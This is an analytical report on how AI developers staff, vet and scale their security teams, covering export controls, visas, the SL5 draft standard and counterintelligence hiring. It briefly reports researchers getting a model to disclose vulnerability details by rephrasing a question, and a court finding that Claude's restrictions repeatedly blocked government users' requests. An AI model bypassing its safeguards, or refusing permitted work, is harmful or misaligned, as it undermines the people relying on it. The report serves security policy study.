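Most of what a developer's security team handles is not controlled in this way. A January 2025 rule extended export controls to some model weights, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Chip technology and model outputs are more likely to cause problems. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon may receive controlled information in its answers. Some of that information is subject to stricter arms rules, under which the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

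A developer can't avoid these complications by hiring only citizens. US law forbids most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A job protecting only commercial weights would rarely qualify for that exception. Even a company trying to follow export rules can break this law. In 2023, General Motors paid $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over export checks that put extra demands on non-citizen workers. People on temporary work visas have much less protection under the law, and a developer can generally decline to sponsor a visa.

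The administration has also tried to make visas more expensive. In September 2025 it introduced a $100,000 fee for certain petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, but a federal judge struck the fee down in June 2026. The administration has appealed, and court orders still block it from collecting the money, according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). It has also proposed a separate fee of $103,265, which would be added to the first if the courts reinstate it.

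Together the two fees would total $203,265, or about seven months' pay for a threat intelligence engineer on $360,000. OpenAI or Anthropic could easily afford that for a few senior specialists. The uncertainty may deter candidates more than the cost deters employers. Employers have to enter most new H-1B candidates in an annual lottery, and *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports a proposal to end the 60-day period in which visa holders can stay in the country after losing a job. A specialist with children at school might accept a lower salary in London to avoid that risk.

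Anthropic has also warned investors that its positions on AI policy could expose it to "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel". Rahman counts 219 people approved for H-1B visas at Anthropic between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years, equal to about 4% of its workforce in September 2026. That count excludes foreign staff with other visas or green cards, who could also be at risk.

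### What a British expert could do

The table uses the invented example of a British threat hunter who has spent twelve years at GCHQ and wants to join an AI developer in San Francisco. It assumes that she has permission to work in the United States.

| Post | On a work visa | With a green card | As a US citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting for intruders on the developer's own network | Open | Open | Open |
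| Investigating insiders, where a clearance is an advantage | Open, but she is at a disadvantage | Open, but she is at a disadvantage | Open |
| Securing hardware that involves controlled chip technology | May need a licence, unless an exception applies | Open | Open |
| Testing whether a model reveals controlled weapons information | May need government approval | Open | Open |
| Receiving classified warnings or working on classified contracts | Closed, with rare exceptions | Closed, with rare exceptions | Open once she has a clearance |

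The job she is best at is open to her from the first day. The green card removes the licence problem, but she needs citizenship to be eligible for a full clearance, and permanent residents usually have to wait five years to apply for citizenship. Even then, she could face hard questions about her family and former employer in Britain.

The table would be nearly the same for an Israeli who learned the same skills in Unit 8200, but he would be more likely to need a licence because fewer export exceptions apply to Israel than to Britain. The third row would be much harder for a Chinese national on a work visa, since no comparable exception exists, and the fourth might be closed.

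Hiring the British candidate in London instead would avoid the visa, but export law would still apply, because sending her controlled technology would be an ordinary export. She would also be far from the buildings and people she is supposed to protect.

### The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic

The US government can add to these restrictions overnight. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) relays media reports that traced the order to Amazon researchers who had got Fable to give information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models could find the same ones.

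The controls covered Anthropic's foreign staff, including those working in the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that they covered all of the company's non-citizen employees, while Mayer Brown uses the legal term "foreign person", which normally excludes green card holders. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Just Security, it also stopped its foreign employees from using them.

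On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that his letter explicitly covered deemed exports. The restrictions lasted 18 days and no longer limit whom Anthropic can hire for its security team.

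While the controls lasted, they could have hindered foreign security staff. Mythos and Fable can find zero-days, so a company can use them to find flaws in its own software before an attacker does. A foreign member of Anthropic's security team could still have read logs but could not have used the company's best tools for finding flaws. The number of its security staff in that position isn't public.

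Mayer Brown writes that before the directive, the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

The government withdrew the letter, but that did not settle whether it could send another one, to Anthropic or anyone else. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls based on users' nationality. A developer that puts a visa holder in charge of detecting intruders now has to plan for the chance that this person might lose access to a model at a few hours' notice. It has reason to train a deputy who is a citizen or green card holder, but the risk hardly justifies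 turning down a good candidate.

### The Pentagon's designation and Anthropic's clearances

Anthropic's other dispute with the government is about military use of its models. The company refused to drop contract terms that banned using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the Department of War then designated it a supply-chain risk.

The designation does not directly cancel anyone's security clearance, because clearances come from a separate system with its own procedures. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the law behind the designation authorises "covered procurement actions", such as barring an agency's contracts with a supplier and subcontracts that use the supplier.

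The designation could still cause Anthropic to lose clearances indirectly. A facility clearance depends on having classified work, and an employee's clearance depends on needing access for that work. If Anthropic lost all its classified contracts and no other agency or contractor sponsored it, the government could end its facility clearance. Its cleared employees would then lose their access, and their two years would start to run. There appears to be no public information about whether any of this has happened. It is also unclear whether Anthropic would stop receiving warnings about spies. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but it allows exceptions of up to a year for purposes that include sharing threat intelligence.

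The courts have so far disagreed. In August 2026 a federal district court in California largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. It held that the department had ample support for seeing a security risk, because Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

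On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not yet decided whether to rehear it when Morse, writing on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), predicted that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the government.

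The dispute probably affects recruitment most among people who want to keep a clearance active. A former NSA analyst who hopes to return to government has a reason to prefer a developer with stable classified contracts. Anthropic can still offer her the same work against the same attackers, and many of its security jobs never required a clearance.

### Vetting without the government

Since most posts involve no classified work, developers have to do most of their own vetting. They first need to confirm each applicant's identity. Constantin reports that Anthropic warned investors about applicants with false identities, but in that warning Anthropic did not say how many there had been, who sent them or whether any got a job.

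North Korean operatives have used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get American IT jobs, as Gekker and colleagues recount. Some used "laptop farms", where an accomplice in the United States keeps their work computers switched on so that they appear to be in the country. An employer can catch many of these people by meeting them in person, checking identity documents and calling former employers on phone numbers it has found itself. These checks would not catch an engineer with a genuine work history who has agreed to work for a foreign intelligence service.

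To find that person, a developer has to look at a candidate's finances and foreign contacts, and the law makes this harder. In California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate has to disclose what the investigation covers, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it is about. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and give the developer only a recommendation about access.

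That would solve one problem and create another. The rule about copies lets candidates correct mistakes, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, but a candidate who lost a job because of a secret government recommendation might never learn why.

No developer publishes how long its vetting takes. Anthropic had hired 33 counterintelligence staff by mid-November, so vetting for most posts must take less time than a Top Secret clearance. But the people who are hardest to find may also be among the slowest to vet. For example, a former intelligence officer's previous employer may confirm little more than dates of employment. A bank that does only an ordinary background check can offer the same candidate a contract first.

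#### What the SL5 Standard requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed public plan for private vetting. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from frontier developers. Under the plan, a developer would assign every post one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access the post gives to the most important models and the systems that protect them.

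| Level | Background checks | What employees agree to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A "Private SF-86" form, checked against sources a company can lawfully use | A standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| 3 | The same form | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | The form, plus interviews with the employee and with references | Notifying the company of travel, and needing a second person's approval for critical operations |
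| 5 | The form and interviews | Special rules for people who look after the weights, and restrictions after they leave |

Each level adds to the obligations of the one before, and checks recur throughout a person's employment, from every 18 months at level 1 to every 13 months at level 5. A change of role or a warning sign can prompt an earlier check. Only people at level 5 may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. A new employee can start work before vetting is complete if other safeguards limit the risk. This reduces the delay, but a senior recruit cannot do the most sensitive part of the job in the meantime.

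These levels depend on access, not citizenship, so the British threat hunter could in principle reach level 5. The draft, however, calls private vetting "inherently limited" and leaves open whether it is enough for SL5. If the government helped with vetting through classified contracts, staff who relied on that help would need clearances, and the citizenship rule would then apply to posts now open to foreigners.

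The obligations could also make recruitment harder, especially those that continue after a specialist leaves, because they could limit the specialist's next job. California makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, so a developer there would have to rely on narrower agreements.

### Should foreign nationals hold these posts?

People who want to keep foreign nationals away from frontier models argue that a foreign government can pressure its citizens, especially through relatives back home. Vetting can't detect pressure that begins after someone is hired. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security can't eliminate insider risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. Supporters of restrictions can also point to Linwei Ding, the Chinese national convicted of stealing Google's AI secrets. The Saudi engineer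 accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, however, is not charged with espionage.

The argument is particularly strong for security staff. A researcher may be able to steal one project, but someone who runs the detection system can disable it and hide thefts by anyone else.

The drawback of nationality restrictions is the loss of talent. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and warns that restrictions would push people towards competitors, including China. The estimate covers researchers, however, and the warning doesn't apply well to security staff. A former GCHQ officer whom Anthropic turned down would be far more likely to join a bank or stay in London than to go to Beijing, so the company would lose a defender without its rival gaining one.

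A ban on foreigners would exclude veterans of GCHQ and Unit 8200 who have not become US citizens, and that loss could be serious in so small a field. It would also do nothing to stop Americans from spying. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI were US citizens with high-level clearances, and both sold secrets to Moscow for years.

Just Security proposes stricter checks for people who could do more harm. Most employees would need only basic screening, people who use unreleased models would face a review of their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights would face something close to a clearance investigation. Arms-export rules already take a similar approach in some cases, letting a foreign company screen its employees for close ties to certain countries instead of excluding them by nationality.

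This seems the better policy for security posts, as long as developers don't rely on vetting alone. A contacts review would probably miss a careful spy of any nationality, but requiring two people to approve every change to the alarms makes it harder for a spy to act alone. The government may decide otherwise. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials considered barring developers' foreign employees from frontier models before industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order. Such a ban would probably affect defenders too, since some need access to the models they protect.

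## Has security staffing kept pace with the protection levels?

The number of security staff a developer needs depends mostly on the level of protection it wants. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to publish the size of their whole security teams, so any comparison has to rely on partial figures, the best of which count counterintelligence hires. At Anthropic, the number of these hires has grown about as fast as the company, which is not enough to show progress towards a higher level of protection. According to press reports from December 2026, both companies are still at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

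### How many people each level needs

Many of the protective measures in RAND's 2024 study of model weights take up staff time every week. The table gives the main examples. A developer at SL5 needs the measures in all three columns. Some SL5 entries come from the draft SL5 Standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026.

| Work | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider risk | An insider threat programme | Occasional integrity tests for employees, and vetting of investors | Vetting and monitoring for every post, stricter for people with more access |
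| Monitoring and review | Qualified staff available at all hours | Time for several people to review changes to the code that handles the weights | People to check data that automatic filters have held back |
| Red team | An elite outside team | In-house staff who can find zero-days | At least what SL4 requires |
| Hardware and buildings | Routine sweeps for unauthorised devices | Audits of the code inside all hardware | Device inspections about once a week, and escorts in secure areas |

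RAND's clearest staffing numbers are for people with experience of state attackers, with a minimum of one at SL3 and ten at SL4. These minimums don't cover other security skills, so a developer could employ all ten people and still have nobody to inspect its hardware.

Protecting algorithmic insights takes even more people, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add their measures to a suitable level of security for the weights. They do not estimate how many in their summary. The third of their five levels includes formal data classification, so someone has to decide how sensitive each document is, and researchers write new ones every day. The top two levels limit researchers' travel, so someone has to rule on every conference invitation.

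A developer can aim for different levels in the two areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at the fourth level and its insights at only the second, because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights. It would also need far fewer staff than if it protected both at the fourth level, since the second level consists mostly of good ordinary practice.

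#### A rough estimate for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues set no team size in their personnel rules, but some of their requirements allow a rough staffing estimate. For example, two fully vetted people must always be present in the most secure areas. A week has 168 hours, so this takes 336 hours of work a week. At 40 hours each, that is just over eight people, or about ten after allowing for holidays, illness and training. A developer with three such sites would need about 30.

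The same sites also need guards. The draft follows government rules for rooms that hold secret material, which require someone to respond to an alarm within five minutes if the material is left out and within 15 minutes if it is locked away. Keeping two guards on duty around the clock at each of three sites would take another 30 people.

Vetting also takes staff. If a company with Anthropic's 5,300 employees repeated checks on each of them every 13 to 18 months, it would have to carry out at least 3,500 a year, or about 14 every working day. If each check took an investigator two days, the company would need about 32 investigators.

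These three tasks would take about 90 people, not counting anyone who hunts for intruders or designs hardware. The number of sites, the number of guards and the two days per check are invented, so the total could easily be half or double that. The estimate is more useful as a guide to the kind of people SL5 requires. Few of the 90 would be senior security staff. Some would not be security staff at all, because a suitably vetted data-centre technician or researcher could be one of the two people in the room.

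The number of escorts needed is harder to estimate. A supplier's technician who spends two days replacing chips in a secure area would take up two days of a fully vetted employee's time. The secure areas also have to contain every system with network access to the protected models, so researchers who use those systems would need either the strictest vetting or an escort. A developer would probably vet most of them, which would mean less work for escorts and more for investigators.

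The amount of human review depends on how well the automatic filters work. The draft requires a developer to screen all outside data for hidden attacks and to have people check what the filters hold back. If a developer takes in a billion documents and the filters hold back one in 100,000, that leaves 10,000 documents to check. At five minutes each, they would take one person about 21 weeks. The draft allows the developer to check only a sample, and a 10% sample would take about two weeks.

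Other measures save staff, such as a hardware limit on outgoing data, which nobody has to watch all night. This is one reason a developer does not need to match its attackers person for person. Thiergart and colleagues compare the strongest operations they want to stop to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. No developer could justify hiring 1,000 senior defenders in response, but a strict enough limit on outgoing data slows a large team of attackers as much as a small one.

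SL5 requires few senior people, but developers need them early. Chip makers take years to develop new security features, and an AI developer can influence a chip's design only before it is final. The developer therefore needs a hardware security engineer who can negotiate with a company like Nvidia long before it needs guards. Gekker and colleagues also recommend that developers invest in facility security officers who know about vetting, clearance decisions and compliance. Most people with that background now work for defence contractors.

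#### Six months is too short to hire a team

The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Six months may be enough to activate equipment already in place, but more than half of the respondents to the SANS Institute's 2026 survey said that senior posts usually took at least that long to fill. Anyone who needed a new Top Secret clearance would wait about eight months for that alone.

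A developer that wants the option of SL5 therefore has to employ many of the necessary staff before it decides to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly list personnel security programmes among the things developers should plan now, even if full use is years away. OpenAI and Anthropic must know this, because Thiergart and colleagues thank Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, for contributing to the draft, although neither necessarily endorses all of it.

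### Anthropic's estimate of 5–10% of employees

One developer, Anthropic, has published an estimate of the share of staff needed for security work as a whole. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, defines protections called the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic expected that meeting this standard would require "roughly 5-10% of employees being dedicated to security and security-adjacent work". Version 2.1, released six weeks earlier, probably included the same figure, because Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.2 as a minor revision that amended a footnote.

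Applied to Anthropic's growth, the share implies a lot of hiring.

| Date | Employees | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Just under 1,000 | About 50 | About 100 |
| September 2026 | About 5,300 | 265 | 530 |

Anthropic would have had to add about 215 to 430 security staff in 21 months, or roughly ten to twenty a month, to stay within the range. That is a demanding pace, but the whole company was adding about 200 people a month then.

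It isn't clear who counts towards the share. "Security-adjacent" could include engineers who manage employees' laptops, lawyers who deal with export rules, or the staff who stop customers from misusing the models. If half of the 265 people at the lower end did work like this, only about 130 would be protecting the company from theft. Anthropic could report 5% or 10% for the same staff, depending on whom it counted.

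In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan to build an in-house team with expertise in advanced attackers, insider risk, incident response and secure design. Staff would monitor access to the model weights both manually and automatically, and the security team would review changes to infrastructure. The plan also included regular sweeps for listening devices, tests of physical security, and decoys such as fake model weights. Many of these tasks need experienced people, and most are engineering rather than counterintelligence work.

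#### A narrower target than SL3

Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, despite their similar names. Both are meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies. SL3 also covers insiders, whereas version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy excluded many of them from ASL-3, along with state programmes that target the company specifically.

The exclusion covers insiders working under pressure from a state and "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Before May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The 5–10% estimate was therefore for a standard that excluded the employees best placed to steal a model. A developer that wanted to stop them too would probably need more people, and certainly more who have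 caught spies before.

Anthropic's hiring goes beyond what that standard covers. Its investigators look for insider threats, and in version 2.2 it promised to keep improving its protection against them to prepare for higher levels. The exclusion mainly affects how outsiders should read the percentage, because a company with 10% of its employees in security work could still be below RAND's SL3.

A percentage is also a poor target for a company that is growing fast. Keeping two people on watch for intruders around the clock takes a staff of about ten, whether the company has 1,000 employees or 5,000. That is 1% of the smaller company but 0.2% of the larger one. Vetting and insider investigations do grow with the number of employees, because each recruit must be checked and could be approached by a spy. If security's share of staff falls, the company may therefore have neglected security, or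 it may just have hired many people in other roles, such as sales.

#### What replaced the figure

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, no longer specifies what share of employees should work on security. Anthropic says it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models and now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue about its risks. None of the changes it lists for versions 3.1 to 3.3 concern staffing.

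Dropping the number can be defended. A company can meet a staffing target by hiring the wrong people, and it might be safer with fewer staff and better hardware. Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. If that works, one investigator could cover far more employees than in 2025, and the old percentage would be too high. But it was the only published figure that outsiders could have compared with the size of the team.

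Version 3.0 also gives no staffing estimate for anything above ASL-3. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once models can greatly help expert teams build new biological weapons or dramatically speed up research in areas such as AI. It says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own. Outsiders can't tell from the policy how many more people Anthropic would need to reach SL4.

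### How fast counterintelligence teams have grown

Without figures for whole security teams, the best measure of growth is the Revelio Labs data on counterintelligence. Ma, citing a Reuters compilation, describes the numbers as people hired, not jobs advertised.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

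Anthropic and OpenAI have each more than doubled their security hiring in 2026, with six weeks of the year left. If the pace holds, Anthropic will have hired about 38 people by the end of the year and OpenAI about 25. Both companies clearly want more security staff than they did two years ago.

Anthropic's total hires for this work have grown only about as fast as the company. The nine people it recruited in 2024 equalled about 1% of its staff at the end of that year. By November 2026 it had recruited 56 over three years, which was also about 1% of its staff, as the company had grown more than fivefold to 5,300 people.

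This calculation assumes that nobody left and that Anthropic had no counterintelligence staff before 2024. Correcting either assumption would make the trend look worse, because departures would lower the current share, and earlier hires would raise the 2024 share much more than the current one, even if they stayed. However, Revelio relies heavily on online profiles and job adverts, and former intelligence officers tend to say little about their work online. If they have become a larger part of the team, Revelio may have missed more recruits in 2026 than in 2024.

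A steady 1% may no longer be enough, because the threat has grown. The amount of insider-risk work depends largely on the number of insiders, but Anthropic's models have also become far more capable since 2024, which gives a foreign intelligence service more reason to steal them. A company moving from SL3 towards SL4 should also need more counterintelligence staff per employee, because SL4 adds integrity tests and involves more capable attackers. The Revelio figures show that Anthropic's hiring has kept up with the company's growth, but give no sign that it has outpaced it.

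OpenAI hired 31 people for counterintelligence in 2025 and 2026, but without its total staff in both years, it is impossible to tell whether the share rose or fell. Nvidia is even less comparable because it designs chips, has many secrets unrelated to model weights, and had its own espionage scandal in November.

#### Why one function can't stand for a whole team

Suppose two developers each have 5,000 employees and have hired 56 people for counterintelligence. The first also has 350 engineers who build secure storage, hunt for intruders and test the company's own systems, while the second has only 50. Counting only counterintelligence hires would make the two companies look equally well staffed, but a state could probably steal the second company's weights over the network without approaching an employee.

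The share of a security team that works in counterintelligence is also hard to guess. If Anthropic's security workforce is still within its old range of 265 to 530 people, 56 counterintelligence staff would be 11% to 21% of the total. Either percentage is plausible, and so is a total outside that range. A company may also expand counterintelligence faster than other security work in response to events. After staff found a recording device in an OpenAI conference room, it would have been easier to persuade executives to hire another investigator than another storage engineer.

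RAND sets a minimum of ten experienced people at SL4. According to the Revelio figures, Anthropic has hired more than 50 people for counterintelligence and OpenAI more than 30. But the recruits' earlier careers are unknown, so the count could include both an analyst who spent five years looking for fraud at a bank and a former officer who ran operations against Russian hackers. Even a team of only former FBI investigators would not meet RAND's minimum, because it would lack offensive experience.

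#### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The counts Ma reports leave out the other three large developers. Security staff would be hard to count at two of them, Google DeepMind and Meta's Superintelligence Lab, because they belong to much bigger companies whose security teams protect the AI researchers along with everyone else. A Google engineer who maintains the login system helps protect DeepMind's weights but might not appear in any count of DeepMind's staff. Dividing the parent company's security team by its total workforce would also be misleading, because most of that team's work has nothing to do with frontier models.

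Visible precautions, such as Meta's closed lab building, are limited evidence of senior security staffing. OpenAI has also separated its private meeting rooms from its public ones and set different access rules for each, according to the Financial Times investigation that Constantin summarises. A few guards can watch doors and approve visits without any senior specialist. xAI's job adverts show that it has been looking for detection engineers and security analysts, but not how many it employs.

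### The level that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached

Staffing figures are only indirect evidence of protection. The Financial Times reported on the protection level itself on 4 December 2026. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating. The judgements come from different people, who had different amounts of information.

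| Who made the judgement | Companies covered | Access to internal systems | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, according to Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | None, according to Anthropic | At or just below SL3 |
| Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official | OpenAI and Anthropic | Not stated | Neither is fully at SL3 |
| Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report | Mainly itself | Full | Not secure enough against sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attacks |

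Rosen, who has studied the security practices of both companies, told the Financial Times that "Anthropic and OpenAI are not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Her assessment is slightly harsher than that of the unnamed sources, who allowed that a company might be at SL3. A company at SL3 or just below it would still be poorly protected against a determined state.

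Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been characterised, and said RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation because much of what separates one level from the next can't be seen from outside, such as how many employees can read the weights, or whether anyone reviews a code change before it takes effect. An outside assessor could miss good defences that a company keeps secret, but could also miss a forgotten account with full access to the weights, so better access might have either raised or lowered the rating.

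The ratings also reached the public indirectly, through unnamed sources, and Reuters said that it could not independently verify the report. Each level summarizes dozens of separate measures, and the published accounts do not list which ones the companies had failed to meet. It is therefore impossible to know how many improvements they would need to reach SL3.

Anthropic's risk report is stronger evidence on the main point, because the company had full access and little reason to make itself look worse. Faisal reports that Anthropic said in it that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4 or beyond. Anthropic treated sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days as outside the scope of its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met that standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

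Anthropic's statement about other developers deserves less weight, since it can't inspect their systems either. Google has defended itself against state attackers since 2010 and may be ahead in some areas. Still, Anthropic's view of its own security fits RAND's rating fairly well, and neither suggests that the company has reached SL4.

This agreement also explains how Anthropic could say it met its own ASL-3 standard while Rosen said the company fell short of SL3. ASL-3 excludes the insiders with the most access, so the company could meet every requirement and still lack protections that RAND expects at SL3.

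The ratings can't show how much the recent hiring has helped. A single result from December 2026 isn't enough to establish a trend, and a recruit who arrived in October had little time to change anything by then. A bigger counterintelligence team also wouldn't necessarily raise a company's level, because a developer with excellent investigators but weak network security is still open to theft over the network.

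Both companies have recruited from US intelligence agencies, so each almost certainly has the one person with experience of state attackers that RAND asks for at SL3. If the companies are below SL3, they must be missing something else. They may have too few engineers to carry out the work, or they may not have introduced measures that they already have enough people to introduce.

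## Is the limit a lack of people or a lack of priority?

OpenAI and Anthropic have hired many more counterintelligence staff this year but, according to press reports, are still at or just below SL3. One explanation is that they can't hire enough of the experts they need to become more secure. The other is that they already know what to do but hold back because isolated networks, restricted access and supplier checks would slow their research. The public record fits the second explanation better, at least for Anthropic, but the two are hard to separate.

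### What each explanation predicts

If a developer lacks people, we would expect it to have funded senior posts that it failed to fill, and to be missing protections that only those experts could build. If it lacks priority, we would expect its security budget to be small relative to the risks it describes, or well-known protections to be missing even though its posts are filled.

Neither company publishes a security budget, and there is only weak evidence that their senior posts stay empty. There is a decent argument that they need people who are hard to find. Constantin quotes the chief executive of Strider, an intelligence firm, who says that spies target Big Tech "in the same way" as they target countries, and few people outside government have defended anything against that kind of spying. But both companies have found some of these people and are paying them well, which rules out the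 simplest priority explanation, that executives don't care.

A lack of priority could still explain which security measures a developer adopts. Developers have the money to hire investigators, but an isolated network slows research, and they can't buy back the lost time. A company that puts speed first would therefore hire investigators and install turnstiles but put off isolation.

Suppose 200 researchers work on a network with no internet connection. Each wants to bring in two pieces of outside software a month, and checking each piece for hidden attacks takes a reviewer two hours. The 400 checks would take 800 hours a month, enough work for five full-time reviewers. A single reviewer would get through only 80 a month, and the queue would keep growing. If the waiting slows research by 10%, the developer loses about five weeks of progress a year.

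I made these numbers up, but they show why the explanations are hard to separate. Isolation is slow partly because there are too few reviewers, and reviewers who understand both machine-learning code and state attackers are hard to find. A developer with enough of them would lose less time and might choose isolation. Some delay would remain however many it hired, because a researcher with a new idea would still have to ask before trying it.

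### The critics and the companies

Brianna Rosen, the former National Security Council official who put both companies below SL3, gives some support to each side. According to Mehta, she says better security would require the companies to isolate their systems, tighten supply-chain controls and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow model development. She also argues that the companies would benefit from the government's classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. If she is right, giving security higher priority would help but would not be enough.

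Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA and was later a deputy national security adviser, is more critical of the companies. She said that they "could do a lot more" and that the government should make them do it, Mehta reports. According to Faisal, she also sees a mismatch between what they say about risk and what they spend on cybersecurity. If they could do a lot more now, a lack of recruits can't be their main obstacle. But the published accounts of her remarks include no spending figures or list of skipped measures, so outsiders can't check her judgement.

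In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who helped write RAND's study of model weights, explains why a company might underinvest even if it took security seriously. Much of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model to use in a future war, the developer's profits would be unaffected in peacetime. A developer that invests heavily on its own also falls behind rivals that don't.

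Nevo finds the same reluctance in the companies' published plans. When he wrote, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Both may have changed their plans since. A company can set a high security target before it has hired the people to reach it, so a staff shortage is not a good excuse for a low one. However, a company that doubts it can hire those people may prefer not to commit to a high target.

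Neuberger's remedy would address the competitive part of the problem. A rule that bound every American developer would remove the disadvantage of acting first, except against foreign rivals.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about competition in its own defence. In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it warns that the world could be less safe if one developer paused to implement safety measures while others moved ahead without strong ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes this passage and calls it an excuse. He objects that Anthropic does not bind itself to the SL4 standard it recommends to the industry, and reads the policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

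Anthropic's argument has some force, because if the most careful developer fell behind, the best models would belong to companies that protect them less well. But it is an argument for accepting weaker security to keep up, and it would apply even if Anthropic could hire anyone it wanted. OpenAI's reasons are harder to judge because it did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the ratings.

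### Anthropic's 2026 security goals

Anthropic's February policy requires the company to publish safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists the current goals and logs changes to them, and its *Previous goals* keeps the old wording. Together, these documents are the best public evidence on whether the limit is people or priority, because they show what one company postponed and the reasons it gave.

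| Goal or candidate project | What Anthropic had reported by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Begin one to three ambitious research projects in security by 1 April | It began two |
| A small test version of its research systems under extreme security | Prototypes exist; it put little work into physical security |
| A way to prove which weights produced an output (chosen in April) | A prototype runs on the live service |
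| A pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles | Not one of the two projects |
| A pilot in which staff reach models only through interfaces, never the raw weights | Not one of the two projects |
| A "strong majority" of a list of general security improvements by 1 July 2027 | Under way, with data-centre and platform security added |
| Central records of critical development work, which AI searches for threats, by 1 January 2027 | Still a goal |

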